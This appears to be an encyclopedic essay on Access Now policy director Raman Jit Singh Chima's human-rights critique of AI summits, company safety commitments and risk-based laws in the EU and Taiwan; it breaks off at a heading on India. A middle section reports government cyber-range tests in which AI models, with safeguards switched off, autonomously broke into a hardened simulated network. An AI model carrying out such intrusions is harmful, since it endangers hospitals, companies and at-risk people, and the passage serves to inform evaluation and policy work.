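# Raman Jit Singh Chima's criticism of safety-only and industry-led approaches to AI policy

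## Who Chima is and where the human rights argument came from

Raman Jit Singh Chima is an Indian lawyer. As Asia Pacific Policy Director of the digital rights organisation Access Now, he argued that governments should regulate artificial intelligence through human rights law. His argument conflicts with "safety-only" policy, which treats severe risks from the most capable models as the main or only problem, and with "industry-led" policy, in which AI companies set the agenda or write their own obligations. Both phrases are descriptive labels, and there is no evidence that Chima used either.

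Much of the dispute has taken place around a series of international AI summits, the first three held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. New Delhi hosted the fourth in February 2026, the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Access Now had worked on AI for years before the first summit, and most of what Chima later put to governments came from that earlier work by colleagues.

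### From net neutrality to Access Now

Chima studied law at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, where he co-founded the *Indian Journal of Law and Technology*. According to a RightsCon conference biography, *Raman Jit Singh Chima*, he also clerked at the Supreme Court of India and contributed to Freedom House's first report on internet freedom, in 2009. From 2010 to 2014 he was a policy counsel and government affairs manager for Google in Delhi, which gave him experience of technology lobbying from the company side before he moved to the other side.

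Chima became known for his public work on internet issues. He co-founded SaveTheInternet.in, a campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, without favouring services that pay them. He also assisted the legal team in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the Supreme Court in 2015 struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act. That section had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. He later helped found the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and the Article 21 Trust, named after the constitutional right to life and liberty.

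None of this concerned AI, but the method carried over. In both fights, campaigners wanted a binding rule from a public authority, a regulator in the first and a court in the second. Chima might well have little patience for company pledges as a result, though this is only an inference from his career.

At Access Now, Chima was Senior International Counsel and regional policy director, and he led the organisation's cybersecurity work worldwide. He also took part in United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace and on a cybercrime convention, according to *Mr Raman Jit Singh Chima*, a speaker biography from Singapore International Cyber Week. Access Now has since labelled its own page on him, *Raman Jit Singh Chima*, "Archived Bio", but the page gives no leaving date or later post. Namrata Maheshwari, who signed two AI submissions with Chima, now leads the organisation's policy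 work in the region, according to Access Now's *Namrata Maheshwari*.

Access Now is an international non-profit, more than 15 years old, with staff or expertise in over 20 countries. It runs a 24-hour digital security helpline for people at risk, such as activists and journalists, makes grants to local groups, lobbies governments and companies, and holds the annual RightsCon conference. It has special consultative status at the United Nations. Access Now is an advocacy organisation, and it argues a case in its papers on AI. On its website's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, it demands global rules that are "binding, enforceable, and rooted in human rights law".

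### Rights first or risk first

Regulators who take a risk-based approach grade AI systems by the harm they are likely to do and attach duties to each grade. A spam filter might carry few duties or none, while software that ranks job applicants would carry many. Under a human rights-based approach, regulators first ask whether a use is compatible with international human rights law, and they forbid it if it isn't, however much testing or paperwork the developer has done.

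Facial recognition in public places shows the difference. A risk-based law might put cameras that identify every passer-by in its highest risk category, then require the operator to test their accuracy, keep logs and have a person check each match. Access Now holds that such surveillance is incompatible with human rights however carefully the operator runs it, and greater accuracy would only make the surveillance more complete.

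The legal basis is clearest in Access Now's *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024), which Chima and J.S. Vakau, the organisation's senior policy analyst for East Asia, sent to the Taiwanese government. They named the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the international covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and gave non-discrimination as an example of a principle that bears on AI. The two covenants, from 1966, are treaties that bind the states that ratify them, while the 1948 Declaration is not a treaty.

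They do not directly bind companies, so for companies Access Now turns to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how its business affects people's rights, dealing with the harm, and telling the public how it did so. People whose rights have been harmed should also have an effective remedy, although OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* pointed out that it was still unclear what a remedy for harm done by AI would look like.

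The Guiding Principles are awkward for Access Now because they are not law. A company that signs up to them makes a voluntary public commitment, which is the kind of promise Access Now objects to elsewhere. This problem can be resolved only if governments write due diligence into statute, as Access Now has asked them to do.

The harder problem is to decide when a use is incompatible with human rights. In Access Now's *Submission on Sri Lanka's draft National Strategy on AI* (2025), Chima, Maheshwari and their colleague Shruti Narayan proposed a test. A government should ban a use of AI when the harm or risk to human rights is irreversible, nobody can mitigate it, and no adequate remedy or other safeguard exists. Their list of such uses includes:

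- indiscriminate biometric surveillance, meaning the capture of faces or other bodily data in public places
- autonomous lethal weapons, and any military decision by AI that may affect human life
- systems that alone determine whether a person can get an essential service
- systems that decide who may cross a national border

This is less absolute than the talk of non-negotiable rights suggests. Applying the test means estimating how bad a harm is and whether safeguards would reduce it, which is effectively a risk assessment. Human rights law often works similarly, since states may limit privacy or free expression when the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. So the disagreement is narrower than "rights versus risks" and concerns what counts as a harm, who has to prove what, and whether the answer can be no.

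Chima, Maheshwari and Narayan gave a Dutch example of what can happen when nobody considers rights early enough. The government used an algorithm to profile childcare benefit applicants, and the algorithm treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as signs of possible fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered them to pay the money back. Many fell into poverty, and the state took some children into care. The government resigned in 2021. An official who began with human rights would have had reason to stop the system before it ran, because singling people out for their nationality is a discrimination problem regardless of the fraud statistics. A good risk assessment might also have stopped it, but only if the assessors had counted discrimination as a risk.

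### The Toronto Declaration and the quarrel with "AI ethics"

Access Now was making a version of this case by 2018. Advances in machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, had led to widespread enthusiasm and many "AI ethics guidelines". At RightsCon that year, Access Now and other groups launched the Toronto Declaration to press for equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems. The choice of rights made sense because a system that learns from past decisions can also learn the prejudice in them.

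Access Now objected that nobody could enforce the guidelines. Six years later, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, it called them "toothless" and grouped them with other proposals for companies to regulate themselves. An ethical principle such as fairness can mean whatever its author wants, while human rights at least have agreed texts and, as OpenGlobalRights noted, widely accepted standards for putting them into practice.

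Access Now also took part in EU policymaking from the inside. Fanny Hidvegi, who led its European policy work, sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published the EU's ethics guidelines in 2019.

### "Rights, not risks"

The argument turned to law in 2020, when the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed in a White Paper to regulate AI by risk. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health, and the particular use was itself likely to cause significant risks. Some uses, such as AI in hiring, might count as high-risk whatever the sector. Others in the debate wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now replied in October 2020 that the purpose of identifying risks was to protect rights, not to keep the high-risk list short.

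Access Now published the fullest statement of the argument, *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, on 17 February 2021. Chima and Vakau later credited the article to Daniel Leufer and Hidvegi. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reposted it that March and also named Estelle Massé, Access Now's data protection lead, as a contributor.

Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) accepted that risk assessment is useful when a company weighs dangers to its own operations, but they objected to having companies weigh those dangers against other people's fundamental rights. A company that wants to sell a product has a reason to play down the danger, and a product wrongly graded "low risk" escapes proper oversight. They added that no grade can fix some uses, and named remote biometric identification, software that claims to detect a person's gender, and other forms of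 behavioural prediction.

Many in industry described the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as risk-based, which would have made it a model for the Commission's plan. Hidvegi and colleagues answered that the GDPR gives people rights over their data and places duties on whoever uses it, and that it calls for risk assessment only in particular situations, such as data breaches. The EU's data protection authorities had supported this view, stating that these rights hold "regardless of the level of the risks".

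In place of the Commission's plan, they wanted compulsory human rights impact assessments, which study how a system affects people's rights. Every application in every field, public or private, would need one before it went into use and regularly afterwards, and whoever wanted to build or use the system would bear the burden of proof. A risk assessment could then help decide how to act on the findings. They also wanted to ban uses that no safeguard could make acceptable, and 61 other European organisations joined Access Now in calling for such "red lines".

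The criticism of the Commission is stronger than the proposed alternative. Letting companies grade their own products is a problem, but an impact assessment written by the company has the same weakness. Hidvegi and colleagues were not entirely clear about who should do the assessment. In one place they asked for independent experts and regulators, and in another they put the burden on the developer. The two positions are compatible if the company has to make its case and outsiders judge it, but that would mean paying a great many outsiders. Assessing every application would also cover spam filters as well as police cameras, whereas the main attraction of grading by risk is that it spares the harmless cases.

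Not every rights group rejected grading AI systems by risk. In *Evaluating the risk of AI systems to human rights* (2021), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed assessing risks in tiers within a rights-based framework. It defined risk as risk to human rights, the rule of law and democracy. Chima and Vakau took a similar position in Taiwan in 2024.

The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The final law, adopted in 2024, grades systems by risk but also bans some practices outright, so the campaigners got part of what they wanted. Access Now judged that it still failed to ban the most dangerous uses and exempted police and migration authorities from transparency duties. In a later law review article, *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Alessia Zornetta, a doctoral candidate in law at UCLA, warned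 that other countries were likely to copy the approach, as they often do with EU legislation. This was relevant to Chima's work because he advised Asian governments on their draft rules.

### Which words are Chima's

Chima drew on this work in the Taiwan submission, which cites the 2021 article, repeats its three examples of unacceptable uses, and reproduces almost word for word a sentence in which Hidvegi and colleagues complained that talk of risk encourages faith in safeguards. In a closing note, Chima and Vakau acknowledged Leufer's help and said they had adapted earlier work by two other colleagues, Franco Giandana Gigena and Gaspar Pisanu.

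Chima co-signed three submissions on AI policy: one to Taiwan in September 2024, one to Sri Lanka in January 2025, and Access Now's *Feedback on the "AI Governance Guidelines Development Report"* (2025), which he sent to the Indian government with Narayan and Maheshwari that March. It is fair to attribute the positions in these documents to him, but not every phrase.

Chima's colleagues wrote the 2021 article, and Access Now published the 2024 essay on human rights and AI governance as an organisation, without naming an author. Authorship matters most for the essay's attack on AI safety, in which Access Now accused organisations concerned with "existential" risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) of drawing public attention away from real harms. Chima and his co-authors cited the essay in the Sri Lanka submission to support a human rights-based approach, but that does not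 make the attack his own statement.

AI was also a small part of his output. Most of what Access Now listed under his name between October 2023 and April 2024 dealt with the cybercrime treaty, encryption, telecoms law and elections. The list includes nothing on the Bletchley summit. Its entry from nine days before the summit opened is an open letter asking India's telecoms regulator to uphold net neutrality.

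## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024: the dispute over frontier risk and company promises

Chima appears to have said nothing in public about either of the first two AI summits. Access Now's *Raman Jit Singh Chima (Archived Bio)* lists his work between May and September 2024, the months around the Seoul summit, including Indian competition and telecoms law, the UN cybercrime treaty and the submission to Taiwan. Access Now itself signed an open letter about Bletchley in 2023, and in September 2024 it published an essay that went much further than the letter.

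### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to plan for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the first day, 28 governments, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was not legally binding. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* describes the Declaration as a shared recognition of AI's opportunities and risks, and of the need to act together on frontier safety.

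Just over a hundred people attended, from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first roundtable covered risks to global safety from the misuse of frontier models. A later one covered bias and election disruption, but as effects of frontier models, so the discussion did not include simple welfare algorithms like the Dutch one. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, although Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) found the announcement light on detail.

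### Two replies from civil society

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Access Now, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American and European union confederations. The TUC's announcement does not mention Chima.

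The signatories complained that the government had sidelined the communities and workers most affected by AI while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. They also wrote that the government had wrongly built the agenda around speculation about "existential risks" when employers were already firing people by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode and police were using discredited software to predict crime.

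Twelve of the groups and individuals admitted to the summit published their own statement on the first day. It appears as *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), one of the signatories. Neither Access Now nor Chima signed it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) describes the signatories as based in the UK and the USA. They conceded that they could not speak for everyone affected by AI.

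The attendees made more specific requests than the letter-writers had. They wanted independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, legal liability when things go wrong, and regulators who could impose penalties. They wrote that companies should not be able to "assign and mark their own homework". They also wanted evaluators to examine AI where people use it and to ask whether it was the right tool for the task. That question is close to the one Access Now puts first, since both allow the answer that nobody should use AI for a given purpose.

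Neither group denied that frontier models might be dangerous. The letter-writers said that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and the attendees made the same argument about laws and institutions. The argument is partly right, because a regulator that can already demand test results from the maker of hiring software has powers, staff and legal precedents that it could use on a frontier developer. But it would also need other skills, because checking whether a model can break into a computer network is different from checking a hiring tool for bias.

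Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that the Declaration was thin on detail and that people had legitimate concerns about the dominance of great powers and very rich companies. But he thought the only alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all. He argued that the internet's designers had never held such a discussion about misuse, and that the public had suffered cyberattacks and other online harm as a result. Bletchley had at least brought China into the talks and given officials a series of further meetings to work towards.

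This is a decent answer to anyone who thought the summit should not have happened, but a weaker one to the open letter, whose signatories wanted a summit that included more people. Martin largely agreed with them on that point. He expected countries such as Nigeria and Brazil to demand a greater say, and he warned of regulatory capture, in which existing technology giants end up with rules that protect them from competitors.

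### What companies promised at Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records three outcomes the companies promised to achieve: managing the risks of their frontier models, answering for how they did so, and being open about it with outsiders.

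*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main provisions. A company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It assesses its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

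The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such provisions "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must take a certain precaution. Amazon's framework, for example, sets thresholds for helping to spread chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automating AI research. Amazon says it will not publicly release a model that meets one of these thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

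The promise not to deploy closely resembles Chima's own rule that governments should ban a use of AI when nobody can mitigate the harm. But under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the risk threshold, measures its own model against it and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments cover only severe risks from frontier models. Access Now's objection would therefore stand even if every signatory kept them all, because a company could do so and still sell face recognition to the police.

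Safety advocates also thought the promises were insufficient. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had written a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed them but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. The day before the summit, twenty-five AI scientists published a paper in *Science* setting out urgent priorities for governments. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) summarised their view that governments had made too little progress in the six months since Bletchley. Prominent safety advocates and Access Now therefore largely agreed that company self-regulation was not enough.

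### How well the companies kept their word

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese signatories it names (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai), had published no policy by November 2025.

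Sixty per cent is a poor rate for a promise that mainly required a company to publish a document. Still, the summit probably had some effect, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. It also cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

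The published frameworks often leave unclear what a company has committed to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave twelve of them low scores on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They allowed that low scores might be natural in such a young field, but they also found the wording too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The vague wording is more damaging than the low scores, because it is hard to hold a company to a promise that nobody can check.

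The thresholds also differ from company to company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes them as ad hoc and poorly justified, and warns of a race to the bottom, since one company's precautions achieve less if its competitors take none. The paper also notes that laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require safety frameworks. This is a step towards the enforceable rules Access Now wanted, but the requirement is less effective if companies can still choose what their frameworks contain.

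### Access Now's essay of September 2024

Access Now published *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* on 24 September 2024, about a week after the Taiwan submission. The essay names no author, but Access Now's *Daniel Leufer* lists it among his posts, so Leufer, who co-wrote the 2021 article on rights and risks, probably wrote at least part of it.

Access Now's essay began with the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, all recently adopted. All of them invoked human rights, but the Act and the treaty contained many exemptions, and both resolutions covered only the "non-military domain". This is the strongest part of the essay, because any reader can look up the exemptions. Access Now's harshest example was Israel, which had signed the treaty while, by Access Now's account, it was using AI to speed up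 the production of kill lists in Gaza. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published a similar complaint that recent AI rules exempted the most harmful uses.

Access Now also described a huge industry lobbying effort to weaken obligations, with warnings that protecting people's rights would threaten innovation and national competitiveness. Some had wanted the Council of Europe treaty to exclude private companies by default. Access Now did not name the companies involved, which makes its claim about lobbying harder to check, though the claim would surprise few people who follow technology law.

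The essay then turned to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of its members and donors prioritize existential risk. Access Now called the movement "billionaire-backed" and said that advocacy groups aligned with it had multiplied in AI policy. It wrote that some fringe groups had links to racist and eugenicist philosophies, and that even the moderate ones took a "radically utilitarian" approach at odds with human rights.

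Strict utilitarianism does conflict with human rights. A strict utilitarian adds up benefits and harms across everyone, including people not yet born, and so might accept violating one person's rights for a large enough gain to others. Human rights exist partly to rule that out. But people can worry about a catastrophe without being utilitarians. The covenant on civil and political rights, which Chima and Vakau cited in Taiwan, protects the right to life, and an attack that killed thousands of people would be a human rights disaster by any standard. The donors' money helps to explain who can afford to attend policy debates, but it has no bearing on whether the risks are real.

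Finally, Access Now argued that these discussions drew attention away from present harms. It wrote that regulators were wasting their energy on "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" while ignoring surveillance, the distortion of public information, and online abuse of women and children. It also blamed a more sympathetic cause, many governments' desire for a fairer share of AI's benefits, which had shifted international debate towards computing power, data and training, and away from rights. Access Now thought both distractions suited companies that hoped to avoid strict regulation.

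The claim about distraction is plausible because officials have limited time, and working on one risk leaves less of it for others. Martin had made a version of the claim while defending Bletchley. He recalled that governments once worried about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and put effort into a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let thieves steal data on an industrial scale.

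Access Now did not document this effect, however, for example by naming a regulator that had cut its work on discrimination to study frontier models. Two counterexamples show that it is possible to work on both kinds of harm, even if this does not always happen. Legislators finished the EU's AI Act in the months after Bletchley, when talk of existential risk was widespread. The Act bans particular uses and also places duties on the makers of the most capable models. The signatories of the attendees' communique, who included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, asked governments to start by enforcing existing laws.

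### Testing the "science fiction" claim

Access Now did not say which risks it counted as science fiction. It can't have meant every deadly use of AI, since it was alarmed by AI in warfare. If it meant human extinction, no experiment so far could prove it right or wrong. If it also meant the nearer-term dangers that companies wrote into their Seoul frameworks, such as serious cyberattacks by AI, the evidence is against it.

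Much of that evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that grew out of the Bletchley summit. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route into it.

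AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months, that a security firm helped and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help.

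| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, tried experiments and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

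The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Other tests also show limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

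The result also came from a laboratory, not from an attack on a hospital, but it shows that the ability exists and is cheap. The ability arrived quickly too, since no model had completed even AISI's weakly defended network before April. In 2023 Martin had listed larger cyberattacks among the dangers "coming down the track", separately from extinction, which he thought probably remote. Access Now's essay would be more convincing now if it had made the same distinction. The people who would suffer from such attacks include the activists and journalists who call Access Now's security helpline.

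The same models illustrate what Access Now disliked about company promises. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI first said it could not rule this level out for Astra and stepped up testing of its safeguards. It then rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and launched it in November 2026 with safeguards in place. Constantin reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, so the early access that Sunak announced at Bletchley existed in this case. But AISI is not a regulator, and OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough for release. AISI's results cannot show whether that decision was right, because the testers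 had switched the safeguards off.

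## What Chima proposed to Taiwan and India, 2024–2025

In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised not to release a model if they could not make it safe enough, but they kept the right to judge that themselves. Four months later, Chima asked the Taiwanese government to write a similar rule into law. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council had opened a 60-day public consultation on a draft AI Basic Law on 15 July, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024). Chima and Vakau sent their comments on 13 September, at the end of that period. The draft set out principles and left ministries to write most of the detailed rules.

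### The Taiwan submission

Chima and Vakau liked much of the draft. They supported its seven principles, its link between AI policy and data protection, and its plan to hold government agencies to AI standards too. Access Now's submission then made four main requests:

- The law should treat "risk" mainly as risk to human rights.
- The government should keep a public register of AI systems, covering at least those that public authorities use.
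- The law should prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.
- Whoever deploys a system should have to reduce its risks, and should not deploy it if they cannot reduce them enough.

Chima and Vakau's last request was to put the no-deployment rule in Article 10, which required the Ministry of Digital Affairs to classify AI by risk. They put the rule's wording in quotation marks without giving a source, so they may have borrowed it.

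They also listed five aspects that any AI law should cover, and warned that these were only a minimum. One was a focus on human rights, including bans on tools such as remote biometric identification. Another was transparency. Before a high-risk system came into use, its supplier would have to disclose the quality of its data, its technical documentation and its intended setting. A public registry would hold this information and stay up to date for as long as the system ran.

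The third aspect was studying how AI systems affect fundamental rights, before and during their use, with a say for the people affected. The fourth was enforcement, because rights and duties are pointless unless the law "has teeth". The fifth was local analysis. A system that is harmless in one country may cause harm in another with a different history of inequality, so Chima and Vakau wanted local civil society and social scientists to help judge it.

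Enforcement is the most important part of the submission but also the least developed. Chima and Vakau wanted control mechanisms that involved civil society, companies and academics, but they named no regulator and suggested no penalties. They also did not settle who should write the impact studies, a question left open in the 2021 article on rights and risks that they drew on. Some of the list may be older than the submission, since it adapts colleagues' earlier work.

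### Is the risk-based approach "erroneous"?

Chima and Vakau called the risk-based approach "erroneous" because people's rights are non-negotiable at any level of risk. Their proposals still kept much of that approach and included advice on how to grade risk better. They asked Taiwan to widen the definition of risk in Article 10 rather than delete the article, and they proposed transparency duties only for "high-risk" systems. They also warned against a crude split between high and low risk and asked for clear criteria for when a system significantly affects people.

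The two positions are compatible if the law works in two steps. A regulator would first ban the uses that no safeguard could make acceptable, then grade the rest by their risk to human rights. The mistake would be to grade uses that should be banned. A simpler explanation may be tactical, since Taiwan's draft already contained a risk classification and an outside group usually has more success redefining a term than asking a government to start again.

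But the two steps don't make rights hold regardless of risk. The no-deployment rule depends on whether mitigation is "sufficient", so somebody has to decide how much danger to people's privacy or equality may remain, and Chima and Vakau did not say who. A ministry that badly wanted a system could declare its own safeguards sufficient, just as a company could under the Seoul commitments.

The Taiwan Association for Human Rights (TAHR) saw the draft differently. In *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, it presented the EU's risk-based AI Act as the better model because the Act's measures range from outright bans to assessments of basic rights, while Taiwan's draft only required a ministry to produce a "risk framework". TAHR wanted much the same protections as Chima and Vakau and saw no conflict between those protections and a risk-based law.

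TAHR was also harsher, and it raised a concern that Chima and Vakau did not address. Under Article 5 of the draft, the interpretation of other laws should "not hinder the development of new technologies". TAHR feared that this would let AI developers get around the Personal Data Protection Act and the rules for finance and medical devices. Chima and Vakau's silence on Article 5 looks like an oversight, since they relied on data protection law as proof that AI was never unregulated.

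### Two cases

Chima and Vakau's proposal and the Seoul commitments both contain a rule against deployment, but different things trigger it.

| | Chima and Vakau's proposal | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in general | severe risks from frontier models |
| Trigger | a use incompatible with human rights, or a risk that nobody can sufficiently reduce | a risk that safeguards cannot keep below the company's threshold |
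| Who decides | a public body, which they did not name | the company |
| Legal force | binding, with sanctions | none |

The UK government expected companies to take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate", but did not give these actors a veto.

The Taiwan proposal would bar police from using cameras that compare every face in a street with a watchlist. The ban would not depend on testing the software, because the proposal lists remote biometric identification among the tools that should not be deployed. If lawmakers rejected the ban, the other requirements would still apply. Residents could find the cameras listed in a register, and an impact study would have to include the views of the people most likely to be stopped by mistake. Local analysis would cover how the police had treated that neighbourhood in the past.

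The proposal makes no exception for beneficial uses, so it would ban facial recognition for finding a kidnapped child as well as for finding protesters. A defender of the ban can reply that the police would have to scan everyone's face in either case, so even a narrow exception requires the whole surveillance system. This is a good reply, but it did not persuade the EU's legislators, who let police use live identification for a few purposes, including searches for missing people.

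The Seoul commitments would do nothing about these cameras. Ordinary face-matching software is not a frontier model and the police signed nothing.

Some general-purpose models can break into a company's network without human help, as two OpenAI models did in AISI's tests. The Seoul commitments suit this case much better, because companies set their thresholds with such abilities in mind. But developers still judge their own safeguards, and companies that didn't sign haven't made these commitments.

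The Taiwan proposal would probably not cover this model at first. It names particular uses as unacceptable, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. Chima and Vakau asked for high-risk systems to have good cybersecurity, but that protects the systems themselves from hackers, not the hackers' other targets. A register of government systems would not list a criminal's software, and local analysis would help little against an attacker in another country.

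Their no-deployment rule is still broad enough to cover the model. An attack that shut down a hospital would threaten the right to life, and a theft of medical records would violate privacy. If nobody could reduce those risks enough, the rule would forbid deployment. But an assessor would have to think to look for these risks, and Chima and Vakau did not ask for tests of dangerous abilities or suggest how much ability would be too much. Their rule also takes effect only at deployment, while the Seoul promise covers development too, which matters if thieves could steal an unreleased model.

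Nothing in either rule prevents a government from adopting both. Taiwan has since gone some way towards this.

### What Taiwan enacted

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* presents the Act, which has only 20 articles, as an example for the region.

Article 5 of *人工智慧基本法* (2026), published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, directs the government to prevent AI uses that infringe people's life, body, freedom or property, or that break the law through discrimination or deception, among other harms. Under Article 16, regulators must restrict or prohibit such uses in accordance with the law. The government must also establish who is liable for high-risk AI and set up remedies, compensation or insurance. Government agencies that use AI must assess the risks and plan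 for them.

Chima and Vakau got less of what they asked for on transparency and enforcement. The Act provides for no public register, human rights impact assessment, list of banned tools or penalties. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch* that it also "does not impose any obligations on the private sector". A regulator therefore needs power from another law to ban a product. The government has two years from the Act's start to fill such gaps. The clause that worried TAHR remains in a weaker form. Where laws conflict, officials should favour new technology, but only if the result respects the Act's seven principles.

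In July 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published the details in *人工智慧風險分類框架*, its AI risk classification framework. Regulators list how their industries use AI, check each use against 20 types of risk, judge how serious the harm could be, and choose a response. A use is high-risk if it could seriously harm basic rights, including privacy, equality and the rights in treaties that Taiwan has made part of its own law. A use is also high-risk if it could seriously endanger national security, life, property, social order or the environment.

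Regulators have to judge the danger before they consider any safeguards. This partly answers Access Now's old complaint about self-grading, because a company cannot get a lower grade for its product by promising to be careful. If a use causes the harms in Article 5 and no current technique can control the risk, the regulator should restrict or ban it. This is close to the no-deployment rule, but it lets regulators restrict a use instead of banning it, an option Chima and Vakau did not offer.

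The ministry's examples of serious harm include both cases. It lists the abuse of biometric technology and mass surveillance as a danger to basic rights, and AI cyberattacks on government networks, life-support machines and company systems as dangers to security, life and property. So one risk framework can cover both the harms Access Now stresses and those safety advocates stress. But the framework does not ban face recognition. The cameras would count as high-risk, and the police would assess their own use of them.

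Chima would dislike parts of the framework. It excludes military uses, and it calls for regulators to consider what society loses by not adopting AI, which is hard to reconcile with treating rights as non-negotiable.

There is no evidence that his submission caused any of this. Taiwanese civil society groups were pressing for similar measures. In February 2025, the month Access Now held RightsCon in Taipei, they called for a law to keep AI-assisted government decisions in line with human rights standards, as JURIST reported in *Taiwan civil group call for legal reforms to protect digital and privacy* (2025). The Act reserves seats for AI-related civil groups on a national strategy committee, which the cabinet set up in May 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

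### What Chima asked of India

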